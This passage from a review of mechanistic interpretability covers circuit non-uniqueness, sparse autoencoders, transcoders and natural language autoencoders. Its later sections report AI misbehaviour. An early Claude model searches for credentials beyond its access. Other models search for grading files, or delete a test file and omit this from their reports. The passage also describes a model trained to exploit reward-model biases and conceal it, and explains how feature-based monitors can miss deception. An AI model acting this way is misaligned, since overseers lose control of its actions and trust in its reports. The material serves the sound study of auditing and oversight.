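Without intervention, the circuits containing *A* alone, *B* alone, and both parts all match the network's output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit does not single one out, because *A* alone and *B* alone are equally small. The two parts play identical roles in the network, so no preference that treats them identically could choose between them. When researchers also test what happens if they force each part to 1, only the circuit with both parts predicts every result correctly.

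Researchers cannot narrow the set of candidate explanations by asking fewer questions. An explanation that answers a long list of questions correctly also answers every shorter version of the list correctly, so dropping a question never eliminates a candidate and may bring back one that the question had ruled out. This argument assumes that some admissible explanation gets everything right. If all of them are imperfect, dropping a question can change which one has the lowest average error.

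In the example it was obvious which interventions to try. In a large network, redundant pathways may be active only in some contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions would reveal them. Interventions can also leave many explanations possible. In the XOR network, 159 mappings still fit after the swaps.

### Self-repair

When researchers ablate some components of a language model, backup components can take over, which is a sign of such redundancy. The best-known case comes from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, performing indirect object identification, the task of naming who receives an object. Kevin Wang and colleagues found that some of the model's attention heads, components that move information from one token to another, copy the right name to the output. When they ablated these "name-mover heads", other heads that had been nearly inactive took over much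 of the copying. Thomas McGrath and colleagues later described the same kind of compensation as the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

Such self-repair differs slightly from the example with *A* and *B*, where both parts work all the time. Backup heads are more like a person who throws a brick at a window only if someone else's brick doesn't hit it. The first brick breaks the window by itself, but stopping the first thrower wouldn't save the window. Redundant pathways that work at the same time also seem to exist. Subhabrata Dutta and colleagues found several in Llama-2 7B that write the answer in parallel while the model reasons step by step.

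Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that a model normally contains several circuits at once that can each do the same task. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could do the name task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and chose the right name every time, but shared only 96 connections. Over 20 runs of the search, the circuits averaged above 99 percent accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

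Some of their other results fit this picture less well. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46 percent, about the same as guessing between the two names. But about 93 percent of the second circuit remained, so it should have kept working if the two circuits were independent routes like *A* and *B*. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the other connections left in the model interfere with the second circuit.

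The 11 connections shared by all 20 circuits were also enough to produce the right name more than 90 percent of the time, and three of them alone gave 86.7 percent accuracy. Removing any one of those three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent. Testing connections one at a time would therefore have suggested that none of the three matters. Since 31 percent is well below chance, the result suggests that removing two connections also pushed the model towards the wrong name.

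Chen and colleagues could not find a good circuit for the whole task without these three connections. They could find one when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched for a circuit for each half. They conclude that no connection is indispensable. But more circuits are likely to qualify when each has to handle only half of the prompts.

Their experiments with another search method illustrate how a more detailed requirement can leave less room for rival explanations. When circuits only had to favour the right name, those found from different random starts had 35 connections in common, about a tenth of the average circuit. When circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, they had 226 connections in common, almost half of the average circuit.

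### Two explanations of the same network

A published dispute shows how hard it can be to settle on an explanation even when researchers understand the task completely. It concerns small networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of items. There are 120 permutations of five items. Given two of them, the network learns to output the permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Mathematicians call the full set of permutations, with this way of combining them, a group.

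In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues claimed that networks trained to combine permutations turn each one into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Mathematicians call this translation a representation. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded instead that neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets. One coset contains all the permutations that move the item in position 5 to position 1.

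One example neuron helps detect whether the combined permutation sends position 5 to position 1. The neuron adds two numbers. The first depends on which position the left permutation sends to position 1, and the second depends on where the right permutation, which acts first, sends position 5.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Second number | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

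Suppose the right permutation sends position 5 to position 2, and the left one sends position 2 to position 1. The neuron adds −2 and 2 to get 0, and the combined permutation sends 5 to 1. If the left permutation sends 4 to 1 instead, the sum is −4 and the combined permutation does not send 5 to 1. The neuron also outputs 0 for negative sums, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to tell these cases apart. The network has similar neurons for the other pairs of positions, and together they identify the answer.

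Stander and colleagues tested their account with causal experiments but still concluded that it is very difficult to be confident in such an interpretation, even for a simple and well-understood task.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier groups had overlooked. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors in the network's weights. In a network trained on permutations of four items, one such set forms the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Each permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners onto one another. The permutations that send one particular corner to another form a coset, so the matrices and the cosets describe the same geometry. Both earlier accounts were at least partly right about what their researchers had seen,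 but Wu and colleagues argue that neither fully explains how the network gets its answers.

### Comparing explanations by the proofs they allow

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by how much each one helps to prove about the network. They wrote programs called verifiers, which take the network's weights and an explanation and return a percentage of inputs that the network is certain to get right. A verifier that tries all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the exact accuracy without an explanation. A verifier that always returns zero is fast and never wrong, but useless. A good explanation should let a verifier guarantee a high percentage in less time than it takes to try every pair.

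Their verifier works in three steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each pair of permutations, it calculates how far the ideal network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one.
3. It calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can depart from the ideal ones.

If the lead in step 2 is bigger than the limit in step 3, the real network must also be right about that pair. A record of the verifier's run can serve as a formal proof, so a faster verifier produces a shorter proof. The verifier checks the explanation against the weights, so a false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't raise it above the network's true accuracy.

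The two measures of quality are the proof's length and its tightness, meaning how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy. For permutations of five items, the new explanation led to a verifier that was three times faster than trying every pair by brute force and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful guarantee faster than brute force from the earlier explanations alone.

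This is a better way to compare explanations than asking which one looks more convincing, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's intuition. But the comparison is not entirely neutral, because the people who failed to build good proofs from the earlier accounts were proposing a new one, and somebody else might have found a cleverer proof. More than half of the networks also fell short of the 95 percent guarantee. A short, tight proof also doesn't show that an explanation is unique, since a different explanation might lead to an equally good proof.

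### Usefulness and simplicity

On the pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss sympathetically, an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network, so it does not have to be unique. In the two-pathway example, *A* alone is a good explanation for someone who wants to predict the output, but it would mislead someone who wants to stop the behaviour, because deleting *A* changes nothing while *B* still works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, rather than whichever one their method happened to return.

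Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a more realist position. They argue that a network's internal computations are themselves an explanation of its behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation, and that interpretability research tries to extract it. If they are right, an explanation can be faithful to more than the network's outputs. Identifiability then matters more, but it is no easier to achieve, because researchers still need evidence that distinguishes the ur-explanation from its rivals.

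When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose between them using explanatory virtues, such as simplicity or the ability to account for many different facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed criteria of this kind for interpretability. These virtues can rule out many contrived explanations, but they do not always leave a single one, and in the two-pathway example the explanations tie exactly. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether anyone should reject a completely different account because it uses one more neuron.

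Another idea is to change how networks are trained. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, points out that training normally rewards a network only for its outputs, so its internal structure is partly arbitrary. He suggests adding training constraints that leave less room for alternatives, but says it is still unclear which would work. The early evidence is not encouraging, since *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* tested methods that encourage sparse networks and found only a weak correlation with having a unique circuit.

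### Grouping equivalent interpretations

Sun and Toneva respond to Méloux and colleagues by comparing families of circuits instead of individual ones. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

They tested the method on networks with known algorithms and also on GPT-2 and Pythia models performing the name task. Earlier studies had found that the Pythia models share one circuit across sizes and the GPT-2 models share another. On their scale, where 1 means indistinguishable, pairs from the same family averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. If this result holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to one many times larger.

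Sun and Toneva could not fully explain some exceptions, such as a relatively high score between one of the smaller Pythia models and a GPT-2 model. The method also does not completely avoid the original problem, because it creates variants of a model by altering components outside the circuit that earlier researchers identified. If several circuits fit equally well, the variants depend on which one the researchers started with.

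### Different circuits that may share one mechanism

Two circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, the model has to continue with D. They built sequences from words at four levels of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed set, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

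Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits for rare and common words, with larger circuits for rare words. These differences did not show that the models handle rare words in their own way, because the connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency level also helped with the other levels. In the four larger models, a core of connections found at most levels recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches at the same frequency level also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search. The researchers call such misleading differences phantom specialisation.

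They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training six small models to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference. The main result is still limited because the tests could miss advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points and did not cover differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component.

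A common shortcut would have hidden much of this. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, not only those the search selected. In this study, doing so raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

The large shared core seems to contradict the finding by Chen and colleagues that circuits for one task have almost nothing in common. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two studies removed connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced each removed signal with one from another prompt, while Chen and colleagues mostly used zeros. When Chen and colleagues tried both replacements with the search method that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, the shared part made up about half of the average circuit with signals from other prompts, but only about a seventh with zeros. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique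 and Transferable?* (2026) found that the two kinds of replacement gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. A claim that a model has one mechanism for a task, or many, therefore means little unless researchers also say what they replaced the removed parts with.

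## Explaining a network through a substitute model

Circuits made of a language model's own neurons are hard to label, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore train a second network whose parts are easier to label, and study the original through it. Lindsey and colleagues used this method to reach their two-path account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

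### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for the neurons' mixed responses. It holds that a network represents each concept with its own direction in activation space, that there are more of these directions than the space has dimensions, and that only a few are active at a time. If this is right, an activation is a sum of a few concept directions, which researchers could try to recover.

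A sparse autoencoder is a small network for doing this. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version. An encoder turns the activation *x* into a much longer list *z*, in which most entries are zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

*z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

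Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is a direction in activation space and one entry in the learned dictionary. Researchers call these entries features, and each number in *z* gives the activity of one feature. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the total activity of all the features, weighted by λ. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly. One of these, TopK, keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers, with 80 to 320 features active at a time.

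The penalty on activity affects which features the dictionary contains. Suppose a network represents "red" by the direction (1, 0) and "square" by (0, 1), and a text about a red square gives the activation (3, 4). A dictionary with those two features rebuilds the activation exactly, with a total activity of 3 + 4 = 7. A dictionary that also has the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it exactly using only that feature, with a total activity of 5. If such texts are common, training will tend to produce a "red square" feature, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

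People or language models then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. In the automated procedure that Korznikov and colleagues used, a language model reads up to 15 of the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description. A second model gets 100 texts, half of which activate the feature, and uses only the description to guess which ones do. The share of correct guesses is the feature's interpretability score.

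### From a dictionary to an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder breaks down the activation at one layer but does not describe how the network computes the next one. Transcoders are meant to fill this gap. A transcoder takes the input of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and predicts the MLP's output using mostly inactive features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

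Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, turned this idea into the method behind the two-path account. It has five steps.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The loss again combines squared error with a penalty on active features.
2. Build a replacement model by running the original network with these predictions in place of its MLP outputs.
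3. For one chosen prompt, build a local replacement model. Copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, from the original network's run. Then add an error term to each predicted output to supply exactly what the prediction missed.
4. Draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. An arrow's weight is the activity of the node it leaves multiplied by the strength of the connection. The arrows entering a feature add up to that feature's input.
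5. Remove the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output, then group similar features by hand and label the groups. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the explained behaviour by about 20 percent.

A sentence such as "the model works out the last digit separately" therefore describes the network only indirectly. It describes labelled groups in a simplified graph of a local replacement model, which imitates the network on one prompt.

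The local replacement model always gives exactly the network's output because the error terms make up any difference, so that agreement is not evidence for the features. A better test is to run the replacement model without error terms. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. These prompts were fairly hard because the researchers used only those on which the original was right but less than 80 percent confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the study's own narrower set of prompts. An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the text was.

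Error terms have arrows leading out of them but none leading in, so researchers cannot trace what caused them. For many prompts, they can still follow an interesting path through the features. But when Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a garbled request for password-stealing malware, almost every node on the garbled words was an error term, and they could not trace where the model's refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because a transcoder will probably imitate the network worst on prompts unlike its training text, and auditors often care most about unusual prompts. Software has improved since then. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports a completeness score of 0.95 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model, meaning that error terms supplied only a small part of the input to important nodes. The score is an average, so it does not show how well the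 method works on unusual prompts.

Copying the attention patterns hides other parts of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature active just after option B in the question. It did not show how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because that step affected which tokens the model attended to.

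### The same output through a different mechanism

Even a transcoder with almost no error may compute its predictions differently from the network. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) constructed a case simple enough to check by hand. The network receives a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative values:

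*y*<sub>i</sub> = *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) + *f*(−*x*<sub>i</sub>)

As before, *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. Most of the inputs are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network with a sparsity penalty learned almost exactly the same two features for each number.

Olah then made one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to *p* as a whole and outputs *p*. Its ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they stayed inactive on *p*. The transcoder could then handle *p* with one active feature instead of three, which lowered the penalty. The network has no neuron for *p* and processes it like any other input.

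The two mechanisms agree on *p* but differ nearby. In Olah's notation, the extra feature adds *p* · *f*(λ*p*·*x* − *b*) to the output. If λ is 1 and *b* is 2, the input *p* gives *f*(3 − 2) = 1, so the first three outputs are all 1. If the first input changes from 1 to 0.9, the network returns 0.9, 1 and 1. The feature's activity also falls to 0.9, so if no other feature is active, the transcoder returns 0.9 for all three. Someone who relied on the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the first input affects all three outputs.

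This kind of feature needs both a repeated input and a penalty on activity. Olah partly fixed the problem by training the transcoder to match both the network's outputs and how they change with small changes in its inputs. This removed the extra feature in the toy example but left some ordinary features slightly distorted. Olah described the note as preliminary and asked readers to treat its claims with low confidence. The counterexample is still convincing because anyone can write down the network's true mechanism, but it does not show how often transcoders for language models make this mistake. Real transcoders have less freedom than the rebuilt networks in some other methods, since they must match the original at every layer.

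Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a network because one feature can write to many layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network of logical operations in which the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that produced the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a similar risk in a prompt about Copenhagen. Separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the network does strengthen the signal over seven layers, the graph leaves that out.

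Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions on the original network. They ablated one feature at a time and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. They also made matching changes in the local replacement model and the original network. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about nearby steps, but are less reliable for long chains of steps.

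### Features in networks that have learned nothing

The features in a dictionary could come from the network's training, from the structure of the text, or from the dictionary's own training. A good interpretability score does not show which of these a feature came from. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For one version, they replaced every weight with a random number while preserving the average and spread of each group of weights. Another version was the model before any training.

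For each dictionary, the researchers sampled 100 features and had a language model describe them. The language model then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted words in new texts were the ones that activated the feature. At the largest model size, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, so that it had no consistent representation. The scores then fell close to chance.

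The control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still produces similar activations whenever the same word appears, so a dictionary can learn a feature for that word, and the feature is easy to describe. The feature reflects a real pattern in the activations, but the network did not have to learn that pattern. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words each feature responded to, and found a difference that the standard score did not show. In random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few words at every layer, while in trained networks they became less tied to single words in later layers.

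The result has exceptions. Random versions of the smaller Pythia models scored lower than the trained ones, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which dictionaries found much more meaningful structure in trained networks. They leave open the possibility that dictionaries learn more from a trained network than from a random one. Given their finding, anyone who reports a high score should also report the score for a random network.

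### Random dictionaries for a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, a real network with a partly random dictionary. They began with artificial activations built from known features, which were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 were active at a time, some much more often than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder, set to the right dictionary size and number of active features, each explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without containing most of the directions that produced them.

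On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the researchers compared ordinary dictionaries with dictionaries whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted dictionaries scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a probing test, which measures how well a single feature can identify a concept such as a positive review (0.69 against 0.72). In a third test, the researchers overwrote some of the features active on "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

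The "close to random" directions in these comparisons could still learn a good deal, so the results are less damaging than they sound. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which let it turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept, but a turn of 37 degrees can raise its similarity with that concept to 0.6. Freezing the directions completely lowered explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of dictionary, and lowered the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another. The probing test is the clearest failure, since at one setting completely frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

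The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that training gave a larger benefit, 3.0 to 7.9 percent of the trained dictionary's score, in a probing test that used the five best features per concept. The researchers also tried the editing test at two other places, one of them in a different model. Trained and restricted dictionaries both scored near 0.5 there, so those results give little evidence about whether training helps. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

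### Features that change with the seed or the dictionary size

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can contain different features, which suggests that the features don't depend on the network alone. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. Only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds in dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B. TopK dictionaries varied more than those trained with the older penalty, although TopK had done best at recovering known features in the artificial test. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

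The 30 percent figure counts every feature equally. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in a new dictionary. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but some still reflected real structure. If a network represents something in a plane, two dictionaries may cover that plane with different pairs of directions. The plane is then a property of the network, although the choice of directions comes from the dictionary.

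For high-stakes uses, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) requires at minimum that each training run produce nearly the same dictionary. Older dictionary learning methods may help. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that some of them converge under certain conditions and can produce better dictionaries, and that the main advantage of sparse autoencoders is speed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that dictionaries can function alike without containing reproducible features, so researchers have to check directly whether features recur.

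Features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Each was active on only some of the prompts, and features were more specific in larger dictionaries. This is feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a general one. Researchers often group the narrow features by hand, so the general concept in the final diagram is partly their own construction.

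In feature absorption, a specific feature is active in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. For example, a dictionary may contain a feature for New York, one for Los Angeles, and one for American cities that is active on every American city except those two. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is smaller when only the "New York" feature is active than when the "American city" feature is active too. As a result, someone who monitors a model by watching a feature labelled "deception" could miss a common form of deception that has its own feature.

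### A risky-code feature with two effects

A stable feature with a sensible label can affect the model in a way the label does not suggest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an example from an early version of the model. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign the change, and the user replied that it had done so before. The model then searched the system for credentials and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

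Anthropic's researchers tested the feature by adding its direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model continued from the same transcript. According to the card, suppressing the feature reduced the search for credentials, and the model tried to do the task by ordinary means. This contradicts a popular retelling in which blocking such features made the model more aggressive. Surprisingly, amplifying the feature also reduced the search, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misconduct and stronger amplification led to refusal.

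Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. At low strength it may lead the model to consider the action, while at high strength the disapproval may have the stronger effect. In partial support, Anthropic found that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and agitated, such as "disgusted". But even the closest had a similarity of only 0.13, so the explanation remains a guess. The feature's label probably described the subject matter correctly, but it was not enough to predict the effect of amplification, because text about risky code includes both exploits and warnings against them.

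Labels can also be wrong about the subject matter, even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first took one feature to mean that a sum ends in 5, because of the text that tended to follow when the feature was active. When they plotted its activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that it detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. Researchers have no such complete list of cases for checking labels about refusal or deception.

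### Confirmation and use in audits

The addition study is also one of the best arguments for these methods. Interventions on the features changed the model's answers as expected, and other researchers found related mechanisms without using transcoders. Such agreement is stronger evidence than a high score from any one method, because the methods have different weaknesses. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already found neurons that act as rough rules, such as favouring answers within a certain range. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark started from the way models represent numbers and found components for a number's size and for its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, so these components closely resemble the addition study's split into approximate size and last digit.

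Audits depend less on accurate feature labels, because people can read the transcripts to see what the model did. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose features related to concepts such as deception and cheating, and flagged transcripts in which a feature was more active than in about 99 percent of a comparison set. A language model sorted the flagged transcripts and removed those in which the model was only reading or writing about the concept. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for, and eventually found, files that described how its task would be graded.

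If auditors know what they are looking for and have labelled examples, a simple probe trained directly on activations is usually better than a dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that probes built on dictionary features did worse on average than these simple probes. A dictionary is more useful when auditors do not know in advance which concepts will matter, because they can inspect whichever features are active.

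Researchers still cannot treat a missing feature as evidence that the model isn't representing something. In another of Anthropic's transcripts, the model was told not to modify any test files, but it deleted one and did not mention this in its report. A separate tool that turns activations into text produced remarks about grading on roughly 10 percent of the words, including a worry about being penalised for deleting tests. The sparse autoencoder's feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but the researchers found no active feature for being graded. They suspect that their dictionary was too small to have learned one.

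## Translating activations into plain language

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences. This was the tool that produced remarks about grading while Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar one. People can read the output without special training, which may also lead them to believe it too readily.

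### How the two models learn

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the target. The first, the verbaliser, receives a prompt that asks it to describe a vector. One token in this prompt is a placeholder, and researchers put the activation *h* where the numbers for that token would normally go. The verbaliser then writes an explanation, usually four or five short passages. The second model, the reconstructor, never receives the activation. It reads the explanation and produces *ĥ*, a guess at the original list of numbers. Training tries to make the guess as close as possible:

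loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. The training has four steps, and the last three repeat many times.

1. Give both models a warm start, because an unprepared copy of the target writes nonsense when it finds an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 guess what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance.
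2. Have the verbaliser write several explanations of the same activation.
3. Reward each explanation according to how small the reconstructor's error is, and use reinforcement learning to make the better-scoring kinds more likely. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from the way it wrote after the warm start.
4. Adjust the reconstructor so that it predicts the activations more accurately from the new explanations.

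For three Claude models, the variance explained eventually reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why a false explanation can score well

The loss measures how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, not whether the verbaliser's text is true. Suppose an activation from a passage about greyhounds is (1, 0). If the reconstructor turns both "a passage about greyhounds" and "a passage about whippets" into (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4 for each, so the verbaliser earns the same reward for either description.

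Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a general proof that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that readers will learn the truth from the explanations. Given any working pair of models, one can consistently swap the words in every explanation, so that "dog" becomes "loan" and so on, and have the reconstructor reverse the swap before it makes its guess. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who reads the explanations now believes false things.

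The loss does not require the text to be readable either. In some early runs without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations became garbled while the variance explained went up. Their finished versions seem to rely little on hidden codes, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

A true explanation may also leave out what people want to know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that a description can pick out an activation without describing what it does. Their example is a model that names the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first shows how Texas entered the computation. If the reconstructor needed only the idea of Texas, both descriptions would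 score equally.

The loss therefore cannot guarantee that the verbaliser's explanations are accurate. The warm start and the penalty may still keep them fairly accurate, and experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

### Edited explanations and a fault in the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used edited explanations to steer Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original result from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared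 and most completions ended in "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The word "mouse" was in the edited explanation, so the edit may just have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 received instructions that included a formula rewarding even numbers, and a user then asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steered the model with the resulting difference in activation, it gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the explanation captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may work like an extra instruction,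 so the result shows that the activation influences the choice but not that it is a belief. The behaviour was also fragile and did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

The strongest evidence for the method comes from an unexplained fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the explanations mentioned Russian before the user had written "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, the explanations kept naming the language in which the model would later reply, and hardly ever named other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that someone had translated prompts into English for training but left the matching answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples of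 this. The explanations had led them to a specific claim about something outside the model, which the search could easily have disproved.

### An audit for a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested whether the tool helps an auditor find out why a model misbehaves. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide what it was doing. The auditor, another AI model, succeeded if it discovered that the target knew about the biases and was exploiting them.

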